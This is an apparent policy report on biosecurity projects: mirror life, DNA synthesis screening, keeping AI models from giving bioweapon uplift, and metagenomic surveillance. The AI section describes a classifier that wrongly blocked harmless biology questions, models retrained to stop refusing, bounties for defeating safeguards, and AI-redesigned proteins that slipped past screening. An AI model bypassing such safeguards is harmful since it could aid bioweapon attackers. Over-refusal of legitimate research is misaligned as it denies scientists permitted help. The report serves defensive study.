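UN bodies have warned about mirror life but set no rules on it. WHO sees few benefits in it beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition, and says it could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary-General's advisers want a global forum that would define red lines. In May 2026, an expert group under the biodiversity treaty met in Montreal and chose artificial cells as one of five priority topics. It had time to discuss only one of them, AI, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026). One of the group's two chairs, Weiwen Zhang, was among the 38 scientists. The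 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity.

The firmest rule so far is a US policy on risky research, which President Trump ordered in May 2025 and the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. The ban covers research that aims to create a mirror organism or has a substantial risk of doing so.

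The rule has two large gaps. Like earlier American rules (Project 1), it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. It also doesn't name mirror genomes, protein sets or ribosomes, so most work on precursors could continue. As of September 2026 no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy.

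The 2026 list of projects sets a much higher goal. By the end of 2028, every jurisdiction with a credible capacity to develop mirror life should have binding restrictions on making mirror cells and on the most dangerous precursors. With two years left, none is known to meet that standard. The Congressional Research Service reported that the European Union and China had also shown interest in mirror-life research, so the goal would require action there as well as in the United States. Meeting it in full looks unlikely, but conditions on research funding look achievable in most of the important places, since agencies can usually change these faster than parliaments can pass laws.

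No state is known to have a mirror-bacteria programme to defend, which gives governments an advantage they lacked with nuclear weapons. When diplomats began trying to control atomic energy, the United States had already bombed two cities and many countries were unwilling to give up the option of a bomb, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Norms alone can still fail, as He Jiankui's case showed (Project 1), so binding rules are worth having even while everyone agrees.

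### What a non-specialist can do

According to the 2026 list, about ten people in the world work on this full-time. The list also suggests that a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on the policy in their own country within months. That is plausible, because much of the remaining work is legal and political. Somebody has to find out which ministry is responsible, whether existing law applies, and who would object. A lawyer, civil servant or parliamentary researcher can do this with help from scientists, and would be especially useful in a country where nobody has started.

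The author also advises anyone interested to contact the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund first, because attempts to shape policy can backfire. For example, a bill banning "mirror biology" would also cover drug research and turn chemists against it. A claim that mirror bacteria would certainly end all life would be easy to rebut, since the scientists themselves say only that they cannot rule out a catastrophe. A petition might also interfere with negotiations its organisers didn't know about, a risk they could reduce by emailing the Fund to ask what is already under way.

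People with less time can ask a legislator or regulator whether their country's laws on genetically modified organisms would cover a cell built from scratch, since many such laws assume that someone has altered an existing organism. Americans can also ask their representatives for a law against creating mirror organisms, regardless of who funds the work. Donors to medical research charities can ask whether the charities' grant terms exclude the creation of mirror organisms. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether any major non-governmental funder will adopt a specific policy on mirror biology by the end of 2030, so a charity that adopted one soon would be early.

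Local residents may also be able to contribute through the American policy, which requires institutions with federal life-science funding to set up committees by mid-January 2027 to review potentially dangerous research. Each committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the government encourages institutions to include people from the local community. A resident could write to a nearby university and volunteer. These committees will rarely, if ever, review a proposal involving mirror life, so volunteering would mostly improve oversight of other risky research.

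Most people can contribute a letter or two, which has a small expected effect. Someone who can spend a year or more on the problem could contribute more, because one more full-time worker would enlarge the field by about a tenth.

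## Project 3: Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence, without needing a natural sample. The DNA is usually for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests or gene therapy, but the same service could help someone build a dangerous virus. Making the poliovirus genome from scratch cost microbiologists $300,000 in 2002. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

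Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, wrote the guide for IFP, an American think tank. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other points where someone could obstruct an attacker, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders, which reveal much more about a buyer's purpose than orders for pipettes do. Sentinel has a stake in that conclusion, and nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Screening also does nothing about pathogens that laboratories already hold.

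### From order to delivery

When a DNA synthesis company receives an order, its software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing on the list. The company also checks the customer, for example by confirming that they work where they say they do and are not on a sanctions list. If the software flags a match, an employee examines it and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. The company then ships the order, refuses it, or reports it to the authorities. A vaccine researcher who orders part of a dangerous virus should normally get it after a few questions.

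The screening software is cheap, and some of it is free. The expense comes from reviewing false alarms, which are common because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one, which would take one person about two months at 20 minutes per order. The reviews would also delay honest customers' orders, and a reviewer who has heard hundreds of good explanations may check the next one less carefully.

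The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains that American rules from 2024 eased the problem by letting companies skip the customer check for certain harmless matches, such as genes for the basic machinery found in all cells. But companies still use different lists, cautious companies lose customers to lax ones, and governments have no common standard to enforce. Since 2024, a consortium of companies, software developers and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and it offers the results to regulators.

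Customer checks are harder because an employee has to judge a person's intentions from a few documents. A new graduate student has no publications, a small start-up has no track record, and a well-known professor may be ordering on behalf of someone else. IFP cites a study in which checks by a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while checks with AI help cost $1.18 and were at least as accurate. A typical order for a whole gene costs $70 to $210, so a manual check would cost 7 to 20 per cent of the price if the customer ordered only once. A researcher who buys from three companies goes through three checks. A shared credential would reduce this repetition and could reveal suspicious behaviour that no single company would notice.

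Desktop synthesisers print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the individual orders. Manufacturers can build the same checks into the machine, so that it won't print a sequence until screening software has approved it. Few laboratories have these machines yet, and it's much easier to add the checks to new models now than to thousands of machines later. In November 2026 Sentinel's staff knew of nobody working full-time on the problem (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

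### Evidence that screening has gaps

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The segment was harmless by itself, but the story helped push the industry to act. Five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Membership is voluntary, and many companies never joined.

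Later audits found that screening often failed. In 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of the 38 suppliers it tested had shipped harmless fragments of a dangerous virus. Researchers and companies argued over whether the test resembled a real attack, so the figure is a poor estimate of an attacker's chances. But the Sentinel staff who wrote IFP's guide have seen several unpublished audits, which industry and governments helped to develop, and say that these confirm the general finding. Some companies that said they screened orders did it badly. One of the audits was by EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes its plan to test suppliers in 2024 and 2025 with different kinds of customers and sequences. Keeping the audit results private avoids exposing the companies'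 weak points, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the Sentinel staff's claim.

A newer problem is that AI can redesign harmful proteins in ways that some screening programs miss. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants with different sequences but similar predicted shapes. They did not make any of the variants. Some screening programs missed many of them, as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explained in Briefly's *Biothreat hunters catch dangerous DNA before it gets made*. The team warned the software developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The team also gave the sensitive details to a non-profit that vets anyone who asks for them, which is an example of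 handling an information hazard (Project 1).

How much this matters depends on whether redesigned proteins still work. When researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. In June 2026, IFP's guide therefore ranked AI redesign below the simpler problem that too few companies screen at all. By November, Monrad and colleagues were more worried. They wrote that AI agents might have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches, and that Sentinel would give screening a lower priority if screening became much less robust.

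AI developers could help by marking what their tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins. It would help a supplier recognise the output of cooperating tools, but a sequence without a watermark could still be AI-designed.

### How many companies need to screen

Screening could deter attackers even though they need only one supplier that doesn't screen, provided they can't tell which suppliers do. IFP's guide gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

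Sentinel's target for 2030 is that 80 per cent of suppliers screen and 90 per cent of those recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would then have about a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of being stopped at the first attempt. That would be a big improvement, but more than a quarter of first attempts would still get through. In Sentinel's own model, which also covers deterrence, repeat attempts and arrests, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefits rise quickly only after 50 or 60 per cent. The exact thresholds depend on guesses about how attackers behave, but the model supports the view that voluntary screening by a minority of suppliers isn't enough.

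### The law in December 2026

American policy began with voluntary guidance. In April 2024 the White House required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. Rutgers University told its laboratories that the rule took effect on 29 April 2025. Six days later President Trump's order on risky research (Project 1) gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rule, but they took 18 months.

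The White House issued a stricter replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must run orders above a short minimum length through software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines must block any job that verified software hasn't approved, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding, as they can for breaking the rules on risky research. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

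Like the rules on risky research, the policy doesn't bind anyone without federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises coverage by *Science* in which researchers raised other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for desktop machines don't cover machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time. A later president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with the last one.

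Closing these gaps would take an act of Congress. The main Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to customers in the United States, including foreign companies. It would require tests of suppliers at random intervals and set penalties of up to $750,000 for organisations. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026, and the House has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce new ones.

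Support from industry improves the prospects for mandatory screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want their rivals to bear the same costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules in their own favour, among the risks. Free screening tools would reduce that risk, since compliance costs weigh most on small firms.

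The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since named mandatory screening a priority. An analysis cited by IFP estimated that a British mandate would avoid £3.50 in pandemic harm for every £1 spent, although this estimate depends heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is. The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member states must approve the act before it takes effect. New Zealand has also introduced a bill. In June 2026, IFP's guide reported that no government had yet put a mandate into force.

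Even if the American and European laws passed, they would leave many suppliers uncovered. About 25 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11 per cent are in the EU and 33 per cent are in China. Some of China's leading suppliers already screen, but the 80 per cent target cannot be met unless many more of them do. Purchasing rules can improve screening in other countries. One German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers needed to meet the American funding rules.

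### A standing test team

The 2026 list of projects proposes a permanent, well-funded team that would place realistic test orders with DNA suppliers in several countries, and also test the safeguards of AI companies (Project 4). The target date is mid-2027. The team would tell suppliers privately what went wrong, check that they had fixed it, and inform regulators.

One test is weak evidence about a supplier. A supplier that catches half of dangerous orders has a 50 per cent chance of passing one test, but less than a 2 per cent chance of passing six (0.5⁶). A supplier that catches 90 per cent would pass all six only about half the time, so the team should look at the overall rate and not demand a perfect score. Tests should be spread over the whole year, because results go out of date as suppliers change their software and staff, new suppliers open, and AI tools improve, and because a supplier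 can prepare for an audit it knows is coming.

Under the new American policy, NIST is supposed to do some of this work by testing both the software and the suppliers. An independent team would still be useful because it could test companies outside the American system and keep going if NIST's money ran out. But the team would hold unusually dangerous information about weak points, and its orders could trigger real police investigations. It would need good lawyers, strong security and agreements with law enforcement before placing an order, so the work is unsuitable for volunteers. Nobody should send test orders to suppliers on their own initiative.

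### What a non-specialist can do

The easiest step is to get an institution to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. This will soon be mandatory for American universities with federal funding, so a campaign adds most at privately funded institutions, schools, community laboratories and universities in other countries. Campaigners can ask the purchasing office or laboratory manager which suppliers they use, then ask each supplier whether it screens every order and every customer, and whether anyone independent has tested its screening. The US government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), and that list will make the rule easy to write. California's two public university systems already have extra rules that a campaign could use as a model. A rule for a whole university system might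 change a supplier's behaviour, though one laboratory's orders won't.

Campaigners should not publish the names of suppliers that don't screen, because a public list would tell attackers where to go. IFP's guide expresses reservations about lists of suppliers that do screen for the same reason. The official American list of compliant suppliers may weaken deterrence somewhat, but buyers need some way to identify them.

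Supporting legislation doesn't take technical knowledge either. Americans can ask their senators and representative to reintroduce the screening bills in the new Congress and to make them cover every supplier, whoever the customer is. People in the UK can ask their MP when the government will make screening compulsory, and EU residents can ask their MEPs to keep the screening provisions in the Biotech Act. Letters are most useful when sent to members of the committee handling the bill.

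People with more time can take on a defined task. In *Five Tractable Biosecurity Projects You Could Start Tomorrow*, Langenkamp describes five that came out of discussions with Tessa Alexanian, another biosecurity researcher, and thinks most would take less than two months.

| Task | Skills needed |
|---|---|
| Write 25 to 40 case studies of honest and suspicious customers, to train the staff who check them | Research and clear writing |
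| Build a tool that shows which organisms a researcher has published on | Programming and some familiarity with biology papers |
| Collect the biosecurity statements that makers of biological AI tools have published | Careful reading and organisation |
| Design a process for privately reporting flaws in biological software | Policy or cybersecurity experience |
| Compare how countries handle reports of suspicious orders | Legal or policy research |

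The case studies are the best fit for someone without a technical background. Alexanian had already written seven or eight, and both companies and policymakers found them helpful. Writers should agree with Langenkamp or another specialist on what to leave out, since a detailed account of how suspicious customers behave could help one of them. For the programming task, one reader built a rough version in half an hour with ChatGPT and estimated that a useful one would take less than 30 hours. Alexanian has since moved to Sentinel to run its DNA security programme, so volunteers should ask before starting which tasks still need doing.

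Individuals could contribute most by working on this full-time. According to IFP's guide, fewer than 50 people worldwide were working full-time on DNA security. Sentinel is looking for someone to lead work on desktop synthesisers, who must be able to work with manufacturers and engineers but need not be a biologist.

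## Project 4: Keeping AI systems from helping to make biological weapons

DNA screening (Project 3) limits an attacker's access to materials. This project aims to keep AI from supplying the skill that most would-be attackers also lack. AI models can now answer biology questions that used to take years of training to answer, and the companies that build them try to withhold the dangerous answers. To do that well, the companies need to know how much help a model gives, and to refuse attackers without refusing the far larger number of biologists who want the same help for medicine.

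### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the extra ability a tool gives someone attempting a task. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, so good studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, explains that a model can attack a computer directly, but a biological attack still requires someone to obtain materials and do laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects biological uplift to grow gradually, with no single moment at which a model becomes dangerous.

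The cheapest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. SecureBio combines several benchmarks into one index, which has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones, but only because their makers trained them to refuse risky questions. Benchmarks can't show whether a model with a higher score makes an untrained person more dangerous in a real laboratory.

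Companies also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help is. Experts can spot subtle errors that benchmarks would miss, but their judgements are subjective and few people are qualified to make them.

The most direct way to test whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons is a trial with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with an unrestricted version of Anthropic's model Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. OpenAI ran a similar written study with 100 people in early 2024 and found that GPT-4 helped them mildly at most.

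Newer models help much more with this kind of desk work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. But the study did not include any laboratory work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that tests laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory,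 with no instruction except safety training and four hours on how to use AI.

The tasks used a harmless virus to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

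The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

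Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell during the trial. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If about 5 per cent of novices succeed unaided, a trial would need roughly 340 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent.

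### What the trial implies about newer models

The trial is good evidence that benchmarks overstated how useful the models of mid-2025 were to novices, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The AI group struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often made errors in analysing sequences and recommending materials, and models have quickly improved at this kind of desk work. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. People have also had another year of practice using AI.

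Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, especially once people can combine AI with tools that automate laboratory work. But their participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to find. Skills that people learn by watching and repeating may also improve more slowly than written answers do. I would be guessing either way, so the most useful next step is to repeat the trial with current models and many more people.

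### Refusals, filters and vetted access

AI companies put safeguards on their models in layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, some also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes. Companies can also reserve the least restricted version for people whose identity and purpose they have verified.

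Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model. Many of these were harmless questions about symptoms and schoolwork. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent. The new classifier still blocked questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because a vaccine developer and an attacker might ask the same thing. Fable 5 therefore remained unusable for professional biology research.

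Vetted access is meant to solve that problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for it. Checking applicants raises the same difficulties as checking people who order DNA (Project 3).

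Safeguards can also fail because nobody has turned them on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's biology classifiers had not covered exchanges with its contractors for eleven months. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to trace. But the public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own risk report, and a less open company might not have disclosed it.

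### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic decides how strictly to protect a model partly by comparing it with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains them. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has treated its strongest models as above CB-1 and below CB-2, with varying confidence:

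| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but "much less clear" than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed |

The thresholds apply to the underlying model, so each Fable model is classified the same way as its Mythos counterpart. A model that falls short of CB-2 can still pose a risk. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

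The tests of Mythos 5.2 show why the judgement is difficult. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a research problem, in one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. Even so, no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overrated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

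Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major AI release, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. He complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have crossed that threshold, and he doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also objects that the company's August 2026 rewording of the threshold for new weapons covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help.

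An outside assessment of the previous model, *Review of the CB risk determination*, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how Anthropic reached it. The decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological findings. This matters because Anthropic both sells the model and decides whether it is too dangerous to sell in its current form. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, each tied to a particular obstacle that a model removes. These would make it clearer where a model falls between the thresholds, but companies would still be assessing their own models.

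OpenAI's system is similar. The framework it published in April 2025 has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help novices make known threats, and a "Critical" level for models that could help experts create highly dangerous new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections before proving they were necessary, which is sensible because the proof might come from an attack.

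### Models that anyone can download

None of these safeguards protects an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't filter their questions or check who is asking. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall the model once people have copied it.

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that, because Chinese models exist, restrictions on American ones would delay access to the most advanced abilities by less than a year. If that is right, whatever Fable 5.2 withholds in December 2026 will be available without filters by the end of 2027. That delay still has some value if governments use it to make DNA screening compulsory and stockpile masks (Project 6). It will be shorter if someone steals a protected model from its developer.

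Developers can reduce the danger before release by removing hazardous biology from a model's training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models trained this way were much harder to retrain for harmful biology and lost little general ability. The method doesn't help when a user gives the model hazardous documents, but it is the only one of these safeguards that stays with a model after people download it.

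### How much safeguards might lower the risk

The best attempt to estimate AI's effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. In a study published in July 2025, it asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters about the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent without advanced AI help, and at 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a team of top virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. With the same AI capability but with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate was 0.4 per cent.

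Over ten years, those rates would mean about a 3 per cent chance of such an epidemic without AI help, 14 per cent with it, and 4 per cent with AI help if both DNA screening and AI safeguards are in place. Open-weight models would undermine the safeguards' part of that reduction. An epidemic of this size would be far from an existential catastrophe.

Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI models would pass tests and overestimated how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio in 2025 suggested that it already had. In a separate survey before the laboratory trial, forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish, and both figures were far too high. The fivefold increase is therefore best read as an informed opinion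 that AI matters a good deal, and the conclusion that the two protections work well together is more useful than the exact percentages.

### Demonstrations for policymakers

Few senior officials have seen what a current model can do for someone working on a biology problem. The 2026 list of projects proposes a permanent team to show them. By mid-2027 the team would have briefed senior staff in every relevant congressional office and federal agency, and in at least five other major countries or jurisdictions. It would update its material as models improved. The list argues that watching a model guide a non-expert through a difficult step has more effect than reading a report.

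That vividness is also the main danger, because a film of a novice completing one step with a model's help would look the same whether 5 per cent or 50 per cent of novices went on to finish the work. Viewers would probably assume the higher figure. An honest demonstration would use a harmless organism, show the same task done with only a search engine, and report how often the model failed across all attempts instead of showing the best one. The presenter should also give the results of the laboratory trial and explain that it used older models. Leaving out the newer models' progress would lead officials to underestimate the risk.

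The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page report by Anthropic on cases in which scientific researchers used its models to develop such weapons. These cases are evidence that people try, but to judge uplift, an official would also have to ask how far they got and whether they could have got there without the model.

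Alarmed governments can act hastily. According to SecureBio, when Anthropic released Fable in 2026, officials feared that people could get round its safeguards. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the restrictions were lifted. Exaggerated demonstrations could provoke similar decisions about biology and harm medical research, and officials who later felt misled would be harder to persuade when a real threat appeared.

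### What a non-specialist can do

The easiest way for individuals to contribute is to support legislation on independent testing of AI models. The EU AI Act names biological risks, and an American executive order, since rescinded, made biological threats a focus for testing AI models (Peppin et al., 2025). SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys, and to give legal protection to companies that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. A letter to a legislator could ask for either. Virginians have a more immediate opportunity, because a 2026 state law directed a legislative commission to study a system in which outside experts would certify AI models. Companies would join voluntarily, so a useful comment to the commission might ask what would happen to those that refused.

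People who work in or near government can help with demonstrations by finding out which officials handle the subject and arranging for a qualified team to brief them. Teachers, journalists and designers could help explain the results fairly. Nobody should improvise a demonstration by asking a model for dangerous biological information, because the model might provide it.

Uplift trials need beginners, so Hong and colleagues turned away people with too much laboratory experience. They advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid participants by the hour. A larger trial with current models would need hundreds of such participants, but few people live near a trial site or can spare 20 hours a week for two months. Forecasting studies are easier to join from home. Institutes mostly invite experts and people with proven forecasting records, but anyone can build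 a record on a public forecasting site.

Bounty programmes suit people who already have experience testing AI systems. AI companies pay for private reports of weaknesses in their biology safeguards so that they can fix them before an attacker finds them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a single method that defeated their protections across a full set of test questions. Terms change, and programmes may require an application and a confidentiality agreement, so anyone interested should first read the company's current rules and test only what they allow. Abbey, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, warns in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* that red-teaming can create information hazards and suggests consulting the funder's biosecurity team first.

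The few people skilled enough to find weaknesses through a bounty can make the largest direct contribution here, because a weakness they report could lead to a fix in a model that millions of people use. Everyone else can probably contribute more by taking part in a trial than by writing a letter, because good evidence about uplift is scarce and later decisions about thresholds, filters and laws depend on it.

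## Project 5: Metagenomic surveillance for unknown pathogens

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known pathogen. This project, the only one of the ten devoted to detection, aims to routinely sequence sewage and nasal swabs so that health officials could find a new pathogen before its first victims fall ill.

### Why waiting for patients isn't enough

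Snyder-Beattie and Alley point out that most new diseases are discovered when an alert doctor notices something odd and the standard tests come back negative. This took only weeks with COVID-19, because people fell ill within days of infection, but it took decades with HIV. By the time doctors reported the first AIDS cases, in June 1981, the virus had probably infected more than 100,000 people worldwide, most of whom felt well.

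HIV spreads slowly, through blood and sex, and an airborne virus would leave much less time to detect it. Suppose infections double every three days, roughly as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and infected people feel well for two months. After 20 doublings in those two months, one infection would have become about a million before the first patient saw a doctor. If people felt well for three months, it would be about a billion. Noticing such a pathogen in time would require looking for it in people who feel well.

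### Reading everything in a sample

Most surveillance today uses PCR, a test whose probes stick only to a genome the laboratory chose in advance, so nobody can make a probe for a pathogen that hasn't been seen before. PCR has historically been faster and cheaper than metagenomic sequencing, though the cost gap has narrowed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026).

A metagenomic programme starts with a sample that mixes material from many people, such as sewage collected over 24 hours at a treatment plant or dozens of nasal swabs pooled in one tube. Technicians remove dirt and human cells, extract the RNA or DNA, and run it through a machine that reads up to billions of short fragments. Software then searches these fragments, called reads, in several ways.

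The simplest search compares each read with the genomes of known pathogens and raises an alert if one matches, for example, measles. Software also looks for chimeras, which are reads that match one organism at one end and something unrelated at the other. These can be a sign of genetic engineering. When the software flags a chimera, another program pieces together the surrounding sequence so that an analyst can judge what it is.

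The most general method is to look for growth. An infection that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week, so software can count every sequence, familiar or not, and flag any whose count keeps rising at such a rate. This requires months of earlier data from the same place, and harmless sequences can become more common too. Tomato mosaic virus, for instance, turns up in sewage mainly late in the growing season.

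Even this kind of surveillance isn't completely pathogen-agnostic. SecureBio, the non-profit that runs the largest American programme, and its partners prepare samples in ways that favour viruses, so they would be less likely to notice a new bacterium. Sequencing also relies on natural enzymes, which can't copy mirror-image DNA, so it would probably miss mirror bacteria (Project 2). Detecting them would require other instruments, such as mass spectrometers or electron microscopes.

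### How early an alarm has to come

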